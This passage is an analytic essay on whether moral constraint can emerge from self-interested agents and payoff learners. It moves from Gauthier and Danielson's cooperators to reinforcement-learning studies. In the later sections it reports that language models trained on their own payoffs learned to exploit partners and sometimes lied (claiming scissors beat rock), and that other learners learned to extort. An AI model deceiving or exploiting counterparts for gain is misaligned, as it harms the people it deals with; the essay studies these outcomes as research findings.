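The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against every partner. It does better only in the first column, where it earns 3 against an agent that would have cooperated anyway. Without unconditional cooperators, the two would earn the same.

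The reciprocal cooperator does not appear to be morally constrained, because it cheats an unconditional cooperator to earn 3 instead of 2. It does accept 2 when it meets a conditional cooperator, but it could not have earned 3 there, since a conditional cooperator reads its partner's program and would have defected against one written to cheat it. The conditional cooperator accepts 2 even when it meets an unconditional cooperator and could earn 3 by cheating. It is the only agent in the table that both protects itself from cheats and refuses a gain it could have had.

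### The "moral monster"

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", and Danielson devoted a chapter of his book to the charge. He defended the agent by asking what would happen to a whole society of such agents. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, whom defectors easily exploit, and so they indirectly support defectors. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both unconditional cooperators and defectors. In the debate, this was compared to a farmer getting rid of foxes by killing the rabbits they eat.

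If a population of 50% unconditional cooperators, 30% conditional cooperators and 20% defectors meet at random, defectors earn an average payoff of 2.0, conditional cooperators 1.8 and unconditional cooperators 1.6. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional cooperators, they average 2.3. Defectors still average 2.0, but unconditional cooperators fall to 1.0. If agents multiply according to their payoffs, the unconditional cooperators die out, and the defectors' average then falls towards 1.

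The defence is weaker than it looks, because conditional cooperators can get rid of defectors too. As long as any defectors remain, unconditional cooperators earn less than conditional ones and become rarer relative to them. Once conditional cooperators outnumber unconditional ones, they also earn more than the defectors. Once the defectors are gone, both kinds of cooperator earn the same, so the unconditional ones can become more common by chance. If they make up more than half the population, a newly arrived defector will earn more than anyone else.

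The reciprocal cooperators' method also has a drawback. Cheating a cooperator reduces the pair's joint payoff from 4 to 3, so in the example the population's average payoff starts at 1.59 with reciprocal cooperators, compared with 1.74 with conditional cooperators.

Philipps objects to the argument on moral grounds. In practice, he says, it implies that we should eliminate careless people so that profiteers have nobody to exploit, or expel asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He sees a similar pattern in Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which held that usurers do society good by shaking people out of their sluggishness. Philipps concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality fails once we replace the abstract players with real people. My conclusion is narrower. The argument may well show which agents would survive, but it doesn't give someone deciding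 how to treat trusting people a reason to care about that.

### When each agent waits for the other

The table assumes that two agents of the same kind cooperate. This isn't obvious for conditional cooperators because, as Sobel had found, each one's decision depends on the other's. When two programs try to predict each other in this way, neither ever finishes calculating.

Philipps thinks two conditional cooperators can escape this loop because either can safely go first. If Laura's program cooperates without waiting, Claudia's will follow. Two reciprocal cooperators can't escape this way, because a program that cooperates without waiting behaves like an unconditional cooperator, which the other program is written to exploit.

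If two reciprocal cooperators defect against each other, they get 1 each instead of 2, which changes Danielson's ranking. The reciprocal cooperator's average in the table falls to 1.75, the same as the conditional cooperator's. The reciprocal cooperator would then do better than the conditional cooperator only where unconditional cooperators outnumbered reciprocal ones. It would lose that advantage as it spread and the unconditional cooperators it exploits disappeared.

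Philipps suggests breaking the deadlock with a default rule: if two agents follow the same rule and it doesn't settle what they should do, they cooperate. Danielson had already proposed a more limited version. Philipps admits that the default is morally ambiguous, since crooks also stand by one another. It restores the 2 in the table, but the programmer has to add it to the reciprocal cooperator's rule.

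### Is there a best rule?

Philipps sorts rules by how much they take into account. At the lowest level an agent simply cooperates or defects. One level up, it responds to what the other agent is expected to do, which gives four possible rules:

- cooperate in either case;
- cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, as Gauthier proposed;
- defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors;
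- defect in either case.

A rule at the next level responds to which of these four the other agent follows, so there are 16 such rules. One of them, Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, cooperates with Gauthier's rule and defects against the other three. The level above that has 65,536 rules, including one that defects against Danielson's reciprocal cooperator and cooperates with everybody else. Philipps suggests that this rule might survive alongside others that dealt with defectors, although it looks foolish because it would cooperate even with defectors itself.

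Philipps doubts that any rule could be the most rational and the most moral once and for all, because it is always possible to move up a level. He offers this as a hypothesis without proving it. He also questions whether exploiting trusting partners is more rational even in the short run, since bargaining takes time. He cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores succeeded partly because customers could rely on their fixed prices, a practice that Weber traced to religious and moral origins.

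The encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* reaches a related conclusion about repeated games. Tit-for-tat is rational to play if enough others play it, but so are infinitely many other strategies. Game theory therefore leaves many feasible norms to choose from and can't identify one as the moral principle that reason requires.

The best rule also depends on the game. Danielson tested his agents in Chicken as well, a game Philipps illustrates with two farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. If we use the same four payoffs, a farmer gets 3 if only the neighbour repairs the dike, 2 if both do, 1 if she repairs it alone and 0 if neither does and the sea floods their land. Refusing to help a defector now lowers her payoff from 1 to 0.

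In this game a bully does well by giving way to players who stand firm and taking advantage of those who yield. Philipps points out that a bully that can recognize other bullies follows almost the same rule as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Against the four rules above, the two differ only in the last case, where the bully gives in to a committed defector and the reciprocal cooperator does not. This resemblance gives Gauthier's charge some support.

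### Copying, testing and breeding principles

According to the publisher's summary, *Artificial Morality* goes further than Gauthier by promoting the communication, testing and copying of principles. A maximizer can become constrained by copying, without working through Gauthier's argument. It can adopt the rule of an agent that is doing better and follow that rule from then on.

Whether a defector that copies the most successful agent would copy a constrained one depends on the other agents in the population. In the population where three in ten agents are conditional cooperators, defectors earn the most, so it would remain a defector. In the population with reciprocal cooperators, it would copy one of them. Copying requires no moral motive or understanding of why the rule works, but it does require an agent that already follows the rule.

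Testing other agents may also lower an agent's payoff, and the book has a chapter on information and its costs. Suppose that reading another agent's program takes 0.1 points off the reader's payoff. In a population without defectors, conditional cooperators then get 1.9 points from each encounter, while unconditional cooperators, who don't read other programs, get 2. The unconditional cooperators will multiply until they make up more than half the population, and defectors can then spread because too few conditional cooperators are left to keep them out.

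Philipps proposed breeding new rules with a *genetic algorithm*, a method that cuts up existing solutions and recombines the pieces, as reproduction does with chromosomes. An agent that always cooperates answers both cooperation and defection with cooperation, while an agent that always defects answers both with defection. If they swap their answers to defection, one offspring cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which is Gauthier's rule. The other defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, which is the bully's rule. Philipps then rewrites these two rules at the next level and crosses them again. One new offspring is Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, and Philipps expects the other to fail.

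These two simple parents can produce both rules in only two steps, but Philipps chose where to cut, and he reported no tournament in which the offspring competed. He also thought that survival should not be the only test. He wanted people to judge the rules by moral standards from outside the simulation and breed the ones they approved of, while checking that these were robust enough to survive.

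### Cooperators competing with one another

A decade after the book, Danielson returned to the subject with evolutionary models. The economist David Levine had argued that people in experiments on bargaining and public goods respond to how altruistic others seem, so neither self-interest nor altruism alone explains their behavior. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive evolutionary pressure, but conjectured that fewer would survive if the kinds had to compete with one another.

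Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, tested this conjecture by building populations of agents to play a variety of games. He found that reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best possible cooperation. In some runs the agents raced for what he calls the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences cycled unstably. When he programmed the mechanisms of reciprocity explicitly, hierarchies emerged in which some cooperators exploited others.

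These results show cooperators competing with each other as well as with defectors, whereas the table mainly shows the contest between cooperators and defectors. The cooperators who win need not be the ones who produce the most for everybody. Danielson concluded that interaction built on reciprocity is likely to be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change. If so, a newcomer that copies successful agents in such a population may learn whom it can safely exploit as well as how to reciprocate.

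His models concern selection among preferences, and other work suggests that selection often favours something other than pure payoff maximization. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) survey this literature in *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, including a result by Aviad Heifetz and colleagues that evolutionary arguments fail to justify payoff maximization in almost every strategic interaction. But Gouri Suresh and Studtmann observe that an agent in an evolutionary model never chooses its own preferences, and they wanted to model an agent that does.

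### Choosing a morality along with an action

In their models, each player simultaneously chooses an action and a moral principle, which determines how she values the outcome. In the first model, two people who care about each other play a prisoner's dilemma, and each can be either selfish, counting only her own payoff, or empathetic, counting only the other's. They define a player as having "moral agency" if she has at least two principles to choose from.

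An empathetic player always cooperates, since that gives the other person more, and a selfish player always defects. Suppose that Claudia chooses empathy and cooperation with probability *x*, and selfishness and defection otherwise. With the usual payoffs, Laura can compare her two sensible options:

- If she is empathetic and cooperates, she counts Claudia's payoff, which is 2 if Claudia cooperates and 3 if Claudia cheats her. Her expected value is 2*x* + 3(1 − *x*), or 3 − *x*.
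- If she is selfish and defects, she counts her own payoff, which is 3 if Claudia cooperates and 1 if Claudia defects. Her expected value is 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*.

The two are equal when *x* is 2/3. If both players cooperate two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium. The general formula, where *T* is the payoff for cheating, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection, is

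*x* = (*T* − *P*)/[(*T* − *P*) + (*T* − *R*)].

If the payoff for cheating rises from 3 to 5, cooperation falls from 67 to 57 per cent, but it never falls below half, however high that payoff gets. In other equilibria, one player is always empathetic and the other always cheats her. Both then value the outcome at 3, although the empathetic player's own payoff is 0.

The paper's second model is a public goods game. Each of *n* players has one unit to contribute or keep. The contributions are multiplied by a factor *r*, which is greater than 1 and less than *n*, and everyone gets an equal share of the total. Players can be selfish or can follow what the paper calls Kantian universalizing, which means valuing an action by what would happen if everyone did the same. On that basis, contributing is worth *r* and keeping the unit is worth 1. With four players, the equilibrium is to contribute two-thirds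 of the time when *r* is 2 and eight-ninths of the time when *r* is 3.

In an earlier article, from 2021, the same two researchers applied Kantian universalizing to the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, this principle leads to cooperation half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for empathy. The level of cooperation therefore depends on which moral principle the modeller offers players as the alternative to selfishness.

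Gouri Suresh and Studtmann compared the empathy model's predictions with how often people cooperated in three sets of experiments, and found correlations of 0.98, 0.84 and 0.97. This is encouraging for a model with no adjustable parameters, but two of the correlations come from only four games each. Predicted and observed cooperation can also be highly correlated even when their levels differ. The people in the experiments were mostly strangers, whereas the players in the model are assumed to feel empathy for each other.

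The model also depends on how the player weighs one morality against another. In it, a point for Claudia under empathy is worth exactly as much as a point for Laura under selfishness. If empathy had half the weight, the same calculation would give a cooperation rate of 20 per cent instead of 67 per cent. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann acknowledge that someone has to set these weights before the game begins, and they leave the choice to what they call higher-order considerations.

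For the same reason, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann's player is not a payoff maximizer who becomes moral. She can already value an outcome as someone else would, and she treats the result as a reason to act. If she cared only about her own payoff, selfishness would be the only principle open to her, and she would defect every time. An older model by the economist Julio Rotemberg, which they discuss, starts closer to Gauthier. Its players first choose how altruistic to be, to maximize their own material payoff, and then play the game with those preferences. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann object that this reduces morality to a means of material gain, but the model does describe how a maximizer might acquire other preferences.

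### Where the principles came from

In all this work, the modeller supplied either the principles or the parts from which to make them. Danielson wrote the reciprocal cooperator's rule before any agent could adopt it. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann acknowledge that their set of moralities comes from outside the model, and that culture, evolution or the relationship between the players might determine it. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* warns that the assumptions in any simulation can be hidden in the program, where they are hard to find and criticize.

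One way to reduce the modeller's influence is to include every possible agent up to a certain complexity, so that nobody has to decide in advance which rules look moral. The article credits this method to the economist Ken Binmore, who described agents as simple machines with a limited number of internal states and used evolutionary techniques to test them. But the modeller still decides what the machines can observe, how complex they can be and which games they play. For example, a machine that can't tell its partners apart can't follow a rule that depends on who the partner is.

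Danielson's agents could read each other's programs, which gave them a large advantage over agents that learn from payoffs. A reciprocal cooperator has to know how its partner would respond if the cooperator acted differently, but in a single encounter it sees only what the partner did. A payoff learner would have to find out by sometimes cooperating and sometimes defecting, and it would need to meet the same partner, or similar ones, often enough to notice how the responses differ.

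## What do learners driven only by their own payoff come to do?

A payoff learner that plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with strangers, half of whom cooperate, drifts towards defection. To see whether other strangers would teach it better, let *x* be the probability that the learner cooperates and *y* the probability that a stranger does. The learner's expected payoff is

2*xy* + 3(1 − *x*)*y* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 1 + 2*y* − *x*.

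The terms on the left cover mutual cooperation, cheating a cooperator and mutual defection. Cooperating with a defector earns 0, so it has no term. The slope in *x* is −1, so cooperating 10 percentage points more often lowers the learner's payoff by 0.1 points, whatever the stranger does. A learner that moves its policy in whichever direction raises its payoff will therefore end up always defecting, whether the strangers it meets are honest or cheats.

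Two such learners harm each other because the slope in *y* is +2. If both cut their rate of cooperation by 0.1, each gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's. A pair that began by always cooperating would fall from 2 points each to 1, and at every point along the way, either learner would earn even less if it alone started cooperating more.

Cooperation can increase a learner's payoff only if *y* depends on *x*, so that what the learner does now affects how others treat it later. Partner choice and sanctions can create this dependence, but the simplest case is repeated play with one partner.

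### When the same partner comes back

Let *w* again be the chance, after each round, that the same two players meet for another. The harshest response to a player who defects is to defect in every later round. A player who cooperates until the other defects once, and then responds this way, is using a strategy called *grim trigger*.

Defecting against such a partner gains the learner 1 point at once, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It then loses at least 1 point in every later round, because it gets at most 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation therefore earns at least as much as defection only if *w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 1, so *w* must be at least one half. In general, *w* must be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff for cheating, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection. If the payoff for cheating were 5 instead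 of 3, the threshold would rise to three quarters.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold of one half. No other threat can lower it, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever her partner does. Below one half, no partner can make steady cooperation more rewarding for her than defecting.

Above one half, cooperation is possible but far from certain. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium however likely another round is, since neither player gains by changing strategy alone. They also show that no strategy in an evolving population is permanently safe from being replaced. Variants that do just as well can always spread by chance and allow other strategies to invade, much as unconditional cooperators let defectors back in among Danielson's agents.

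A learner that remembers its partner's last move can play tit-for-tat, but adding memory does not remove the mutual-defection equilibrium, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) warn in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They found that even when players remember only one round, learning can lead to constant defection more reliably than to cooperation.

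Suppose a partner looks only at the learner's last move, and its probability of cooperating is *d* higher after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 point now and raises its expected payoff in the next round, if there is one, by 2*d*. The learner gains overall only if 2*dw* is greater than 1, where *w* is the probability of another round. For tit-for-tat, *d* is 1, so *w* must exceed one half, as before. Even if another round is almost certain, *d* must exceed one half. If a partner's two probabilities of cooperating are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of that is only one in eight, so defection would earn the learner more against most of the partners it could start out with.

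The partner is changing too. If it is also a payoff learner, it is probably drifting towards defection and responding less and less to cooperation, so what the learner has found out about the value of cooperating may soon be out of date.

Exploration also makes cooperation harder to learn. A learner has to try both acts to compare them, but if it defects experimentally in 5 per cent of rounds, it has a 64 per cent chance of triggering a grim partner's retaliation within 20 rounds. After that, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1, so the learner's experience favours defection.

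Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the other player does, but a learner can still draw the wrong lesson from playing against it. If the learner defects once, it gets 3 points. Tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round, when the learner has gone back to cooperating and gets 0. A learner that credits each payoff to the act just before it will rate defection more highly and cooperation less, even though it got 3 points over the two rounds and would have got 4 by cooperating in both.

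### Trial and error

The sociologist Michael Macy doubted that foresight explains much everyday cooperation. People take turns, stand in line and tell the truth mostly without thinking about it. In *Social Order in Artificial Worlds*, Macy (1998) traced these habits to "the lessons of the past" rather than the prospect of future meetings. On this view, repetition connects payoffs to the acts that produced them, and nobody has to intend the result.

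Macy and Andreas Flache published a model of such learning in 2002, and *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated and extended it. Each learner has a probability of cooperating and an *aspiration level*, the payoff it counts as satisfactory. The learner becomes more likely to repeat an act that brings more than this and less likely to repeat one that brings less. It ignores its partner's action and payoff.

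In the version they studied most, cheating pays 4, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and being cheated 0, and the aspiration level is 2. Suppose two fast learners, with a learning rate of one half, both start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. One round changes their probabilities as follows:

| What happens | Each learner's new probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.625 |
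| Both defect | 0.625 |
| One cheats the other | 0.25 |

These learners avoid the slope of −1 because they compare each payoff with a fixed standard, never with what the other action would have earned. Mutual defection gives both learners less than the standard, so both become more cooperative. When one defects and the other cooperates, both become less cooperative, because the defector's payoff is above the standard and the cooperator's is below it.

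On average these changes move the pair towards a 0.37 probability of cooperating, where the changes balance. A chance run of mutual cooperation can move the pair away from that point, because each round of it makes another more likely. Two fast learners that start at 0.9 have about a 44 per cent chance of both cooperating in every round. Almost every pair of fast learners that started at 0.5 was close to certain cooperation after 512 rounds. Slow learners need a much longer run of mutual cooperation. When Izquierdo and colleagues cut the learning rate to one sixteenth, the pairs were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds.

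This kind of cooperation is fragile. If, once in every thousand rounds, each learner does the opposite of what it chose, the mistakes break the runs of cooperation, and slower learners take a long time to recover. At an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection becomes satisfactory, and pairs can lock into that instead. About 70 per cent of pairs that began at 0.9 ended in cooperation and 30 per cent in defection. Once the learners made mistakes, defection lasted better than cooperation, because a mistaken defection upsets a cooperating pair, while a mistaken act of cooperation only makes a defecting pair more likely to defect.

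A locked-in learner has acquired a habit of cooperating whatever its partner does. If a defector replaced its partner, one betrayal would cut a fast learner's probability of cooperating from almost 1 to about 0.5.

### Q-learning and Shiravand and André's learners

A *Q-learner* keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of what each act is worth in each situation. After each trial it moves the estimate for the act it chose a little towards the payoff it received, and it chooses acts with higher estimates more often. Among strangers who cooperate with probability *y*, its estimates approach 2*y* for cooperating and 1 + 2*y* for defecting, so defection leads by 1 point, as the slope predicts. Fuller versions add the expected value of the next situation to the payoff, so the estimate for cooperating can reflect a partner's later response.

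This makes reciprocity learnable in principle, but early results were discouraging. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trace the problem to 1996, when Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found that small neural networks tended to end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Other researchers have had more success getting individual learners to cooperate, but the conditions under which this happens are contested, according to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*.

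One reason for the disagreement is that what a learner comes to do depends heavily on what it credits for its payoffs. Shiravand and André (2024), in *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this with two Q-learners playing a game about property. On each trial, one learner is randomly assigned to be the producer and the other the scrounger. The producer decides whether to produce something, and the scrounger decides whether to take it. The figures below are illustrative but keep the order of payoffs in the study's game.

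| Outcome | Producer gets | Scrounger gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing produced | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Produced and left alone | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Produced and taken | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When both learners counted only their own payoffs and valued each act separately, they ended up producing nothing. The scrounger learns to take because taking raises its payoff, and the producer then learns to stop producing because it doesn't benefit. The result was the same when the learners credited part of their later payoffs to their earlier choices as scroungers.

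Shiravand and André got an outcome that looked like respect for property. Learners produced goods and left each other's alone, even though taking them would have raised their combined payoff. Moral philosophers would call this restraint non-consequentialist, because it follows a rule against taking instead of aiming at the best result. But it appeared only when the scrounger's reward was the sum of both players' payoffs and the learners gave credit to past choices. Rewarding a learner for someone else's gain already adds something moral to its payoff, so this result can't show what selfish learning achieves.

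Their second study is better evidence. Its learners counted only their own payoffs, but they estimated the value of whole strategies, such as "produce when I am the producer and take when I am the scrounger". After each trial, a learner credited its payoff to the strategy that both players' moves formed together, even if its partner had made one of them. With the figures above, the estimate for producing and taking averages 2.5, because a learner gets 0 when its partner takes its goods and 5 when it takes its partner's. Producing and leaving averages 2 and not producing averages 1, so the learners came to produce and take.

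Shiravand and André then changed the scrounger's payoff so that leaving the goods gave the higher total. In the illustration, this could mean cutting the payoff for taking from 5 to 3, so that producing and taking averages 1.5, less than the 2 for producing and leaving. The learners came to leave the goods alone, though a scrounger could still gain 2 points by taking them.

These learners moved toward whichever outcome had the highest total payoff, though an observer might conclude that they respected property as a matter of principle. Because the roles change at random, a learner's average payoff from an outcome is half the total, so each learner raised the total by pursuing its own average. Their method of giving credit also helped produce this behavior. It treats a partner's move as part of the learner's own strategy, which is close to asking what would happen if both players did the same.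 If a partner never took anything, the learner would credit taking only with its own gains of 3 points, and it would start to take.

### When selfish learning loses by its own standard

If selfish learning so often ends in mutual defection, a learner might get a higher payoff by aiming at something other than its own payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested this in a repeated game where each payoff was 1 point lower than the one used here. Every learner started with a random policy, which set its chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

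At each step, a learner compared its current policy with a slightly altered one, testing both against its partner's current policy. A *selfish* learner adopted the change if it raised its own payoff. The comparison gave it an advantage over an ordinary payoff learner, which has less information. Under the alternative rule, *fairness-mediated team learning*, a learner usually adopted changes that raised the total payoff when the two players' payoffs were close. The further apart the payoffs were, the more likely it was to look for changes that narrowed the gap.

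McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 pairs of learners until neither learner in a pair had changed its policy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6 per cent of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one of the two learners used the fairness rule, most pairs cooperated. If both learners began by always defecting, selfish pairs never stopped defecting, while pairs with one fairness learner reliably did.

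The fairness learner manages this by giving its partner a selfish reason to cooperate. When both defect, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fairness learner looks for a higher total and starts to cooperate occasionally. It loses points by doing so, but it can then make its cooperation depend on what its partner does. Once that dependence is strong enough, cooperating becomes the partner's best reply, and the selfish partner learns to cooperate.

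The rule needs both of its aims, a high total payoff and fairness. Learners that aimed only for a high total cooperated unconditionally, and their selfish partners exploited them. When learners aimed only for fairness, payoffs were equal but low.

The researchers then let the two rules compete, with the rule that earned more spreading through a population. The winner depended on how long the learners had to learn:

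- With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning earned more whatever the mix of rules.
- With somewhat more steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start took over.
- After about 60 steps, the fairness rule earned more in any mix, and it could spread from one learner in a thousand.

Once learners have enough time, selfish learning does worse than fairness learning even when judged only by the learner's own payoff. A lone fairness learner does better than the selfish learners around it because its partners change their behavior, whereas Gauthier's lone convert did worse than the maximizers around her because they kept cheating her. A far-sighted maximizer that could choose how to learn would therefore have reason to stop learning selfishly. In this study, though, learning rules spread by selection rather than by the learners' choice, and the researchers wrote the fairness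 rule.

Selfish learning can still survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff, even if one partner gets much more than the other. The study also covered only pairs that stayed together. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) reports that brief encounters in a large population can reverse the bad outcome, and that selfish learners can reach the best payoffs for everyone when they have some freedom to choose their partners.

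### Learners that allow for their partner's learning

A selfish learner could also deliberately influence what its partner learns. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method in which a learner calculates how its own behaviour will affect its partner's next update. Learners using LOLA came to play tit-for-tat. But the computation needed for each update grows with the square of the network's size, which makes the method impractical for large language models.

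Language models also seem to need such help, even though they have absorbed many human norms before they play any game. Piche and colleagues trained several open models on their own payoffs. They renamed the moves in the repeated dilemma A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall the game. All the models at first earned more than constant defectors would, but drifted towards constant defection during training.

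The same happened in two bargaining games. In one, players divide hats, books and balls that are worth more to one player than to the other, and the models learned to demand as much of everything as possible. In the other, players exchange messages before dividing coins, and the models learned to report truthfully how much the coins were worth to them and then claim all the coins anyway. A model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, learned to exploit it. When rock-paper-scissors hands determined who valued the coins more, the trained model sometimes lied that scissors beat rock, although it was rewarded only for winning coins.

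To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. The *advantage* of an act is how much better it turned out than the learner's usual result in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces an act in proportion to the learner's own advantage, *A*₁. Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

*A*₁ + *β* × *A*₂ × (the learner's recent advantages),

where *A*₂ is the partner's advantage and *β* sets the weight of the added term. If the learner has been doing well lately, the added term strengthens acts that also benefit the partner. If it has been doing badly, the term strengthens acts that hurt the partner. The formula assumes that the partner also shifts towards whatever pays it, so rewarding it at the right moments encourages it to cooperate. Computing it requires the partner's payoffs during training, which takes the method beyond payoff learning in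 the strict sense.

Models trained in this way averaged 2.96 points a round with each other in the repeated dilemma. Without the added term they scored 1.0, the same as constant defection. A new selfish model that trained against one of them learned to cooperate, because it could not score higher by defecting. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different family of models in the coin game failed.

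Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation without any such term. Their learners pursued only their own payoffs, in games of 100 rounds with the same payoffs that McAvoy and colleagues used. Each learner played half its games with another learner and half with simple programs whose responses were fixed at random, and it had to infer from the moves which sort of partner it had. Its network didn't change during a game, but it could adapt *in context*, which means changing its behaviour based on the whole history of play.

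These learners came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were facing, they ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they removed the random programs. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the process in stages:

1. Learners that trained only against the random programs became good at identifying a partner's policy and finding the best reply to it.
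2. The researchers froze one of these learners and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned to *extort* it, by making cooperation just worthwhile for its partner while keeping most of the gain.
3. They then trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within single games and then in its lasting policy.

Suppose an extorter cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a partner that always cooperates averages 1.2 points a round, while one that always defects soon gets 1. An adaptable partner therefore cooperates, and the extorter averages 2.4. The partner can be exploited because it adapts, and when both sides can be exploited in this way, each can train the other to cooperate.

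Weis and colleagues offer this as a route to cooperation that could work for larger models. It is the clearest case here of learners reaching conditional cooperation from their own payoffs alone, but with one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs of extorters reached cooperation and later went back to defecting. The mix of partners also matters. Piche and colleagues had their models play against earlier versions of themselves, and without the added term every run still turned greedy. Earlier versions of a model that is growing greedier may not be varied enough to make it learn about its partners.

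### What the learners acquired

All this is good evidence that payoff learners can acquire cooperative *behaviour*, at least with partners they meet repeatedly. The best of them treat cooperators and defectors differently, even with partners they have not met before. This is more than a habit; it is a *disposition* of a kind, and it resembles conditional cooperation.

A moral constraint, however, has to hold even when breaking it would earn more, and the learners did poorly on that test. When the Advantage Alignment models divided items with a partner that always cooperated, they took 134 points and left it 103. Their restraint was closer to that of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator than Gauthier's constrained maximizer. The learners that Weis and colleagues trained mostly defected once they had identified a partner that would not respond as tit-for-tat does. Even cooperation in the last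 of their 100 rounds would not show that they were morally constrained, because the researchers chose a game long enough for small networks to treat it as endless.

There is no evidence that any of these learners acquired a moral *motive*, and cooperative behaviour would be weak evidence for one. People in group experiments often cooperate more after others have cooperated, which looks like returning a kindness. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) offer a reinforcement learning explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports that aspiration learners like Macy and Flache's produce the same pattern, though such learners ignore what happens to anyone else.

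Unlike payoff learners, people seem willing to give up money when they object to an unfair split. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played the repeated dilemma against one of two computer programs, one generous and the other extortionate. Steady cooperation earned a player the most money against either program. People began by cooperating in 31 per cent of rounds with both, but by the end they cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds with the generous program and only 33 per cent with the extortionate one. This difference disappeared when people knew that they were playing a computer.

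The payoff learners had no such concern. They held back from cheating a partner only to the extent that the partner's later behaviour depended on what the learners did. With a partner who can't respond at all, *d* is 0 and the slope is −1 again.

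## Which moral principles cannot be learned from self-interest alone?

A moral principle is *unlearnable* for a payoff learner if no sequence of updates driven by the learner's own payoffs leads it to follow the principle and keep following it. A learner may follow a principle only temporarily. For example, some of Macy and Flache's learners came to cooperate whatever their partner did, but a single betrayal was enough to undo much of their tendency to cooperate.

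What a learner can learn also depends on where it starts, whom it meets and what it can observe. It can learn to keep faith with a partner, but only when another round is likely enough. The most troubling cases are principles that it cannot learn in ordinary human circumstances.

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, argue that people can learn an "objective ethic" by trial and error. They model a person as a learner in a *Markov decision process*, a world where the probability of what happens next depends only on the current situation and the chosen act. If there are finitely many situations and acts, and rewards are bounded, some fixed policy earns the most reward over time. Q-learning will find the value of every act in every situation if the learner keeps trying them all and reduces its adjustments at a suitable rate.

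The theorems are correct, but Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho call a policy ethical when it earns the most reward, and they leave open whose welfare the reward measures. They note that a reward covering all humanity gives utilitarianism, while a reward covering only the individual gives egoism. A payoff learner will therefore discover what earns it the most reward, and if that means breaking a promise, the theorems imply that it will come to rate breaking the promise above keeping it. The guarantee also fails when other learners are changing their behaviour, because the probabilities of what happens next then change too.

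A payoff learner may fail to acquire a principle because following it doesn't pay. It may also fail because the principle would pay but no series of rewarded steps leads to it, or because the learner has no concept of what the principle forbids.

### Duties to those who cannot pay back

Suppose Laura can give up 1 point to save a stranger from losing 10, and the stranger will never be able to help or harm her. If Laura is a payoff learner, she will learn to walk past, because helping earns her −1 and walking past earns her 0. If helping lost her no points, both policies would earn 0 and chance would decide whether she helped, but if it took even slight effort, she would learn not to. If she could gain by robbing the stranger, she would learn to do that.

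Gauthier accepted a similar limit on his own theory. Chiotis quotes his conclusion that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Gauthier did include people too old to work, because they have already contributed. A payoff learner can't use that reason because it already has whatever it gained from their work. It is in the same position as Laura after Claudia has kept her promise.

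Extreme differences in power create the same problem between healthy adults. Chiotis mentions two Polynesian societies on separate islands, one peaceful and the other ruled by warriors. When the warriors learned of their neighbours through European explorers, they destroyed the peaceful society. He concludes that agreement may be impossible in such cases, leaving only coercion or separation.

He is more hopeful about vulnerable people within a society, and points out that vulnerability depends partly on how the society works. Dyslexia is no handicap where nobody reads, and technology now lets many disabled people do work that was once closed to them. This brings more people into arrangements that benefit everyone, but it doesn't help those who can't contribute at all.

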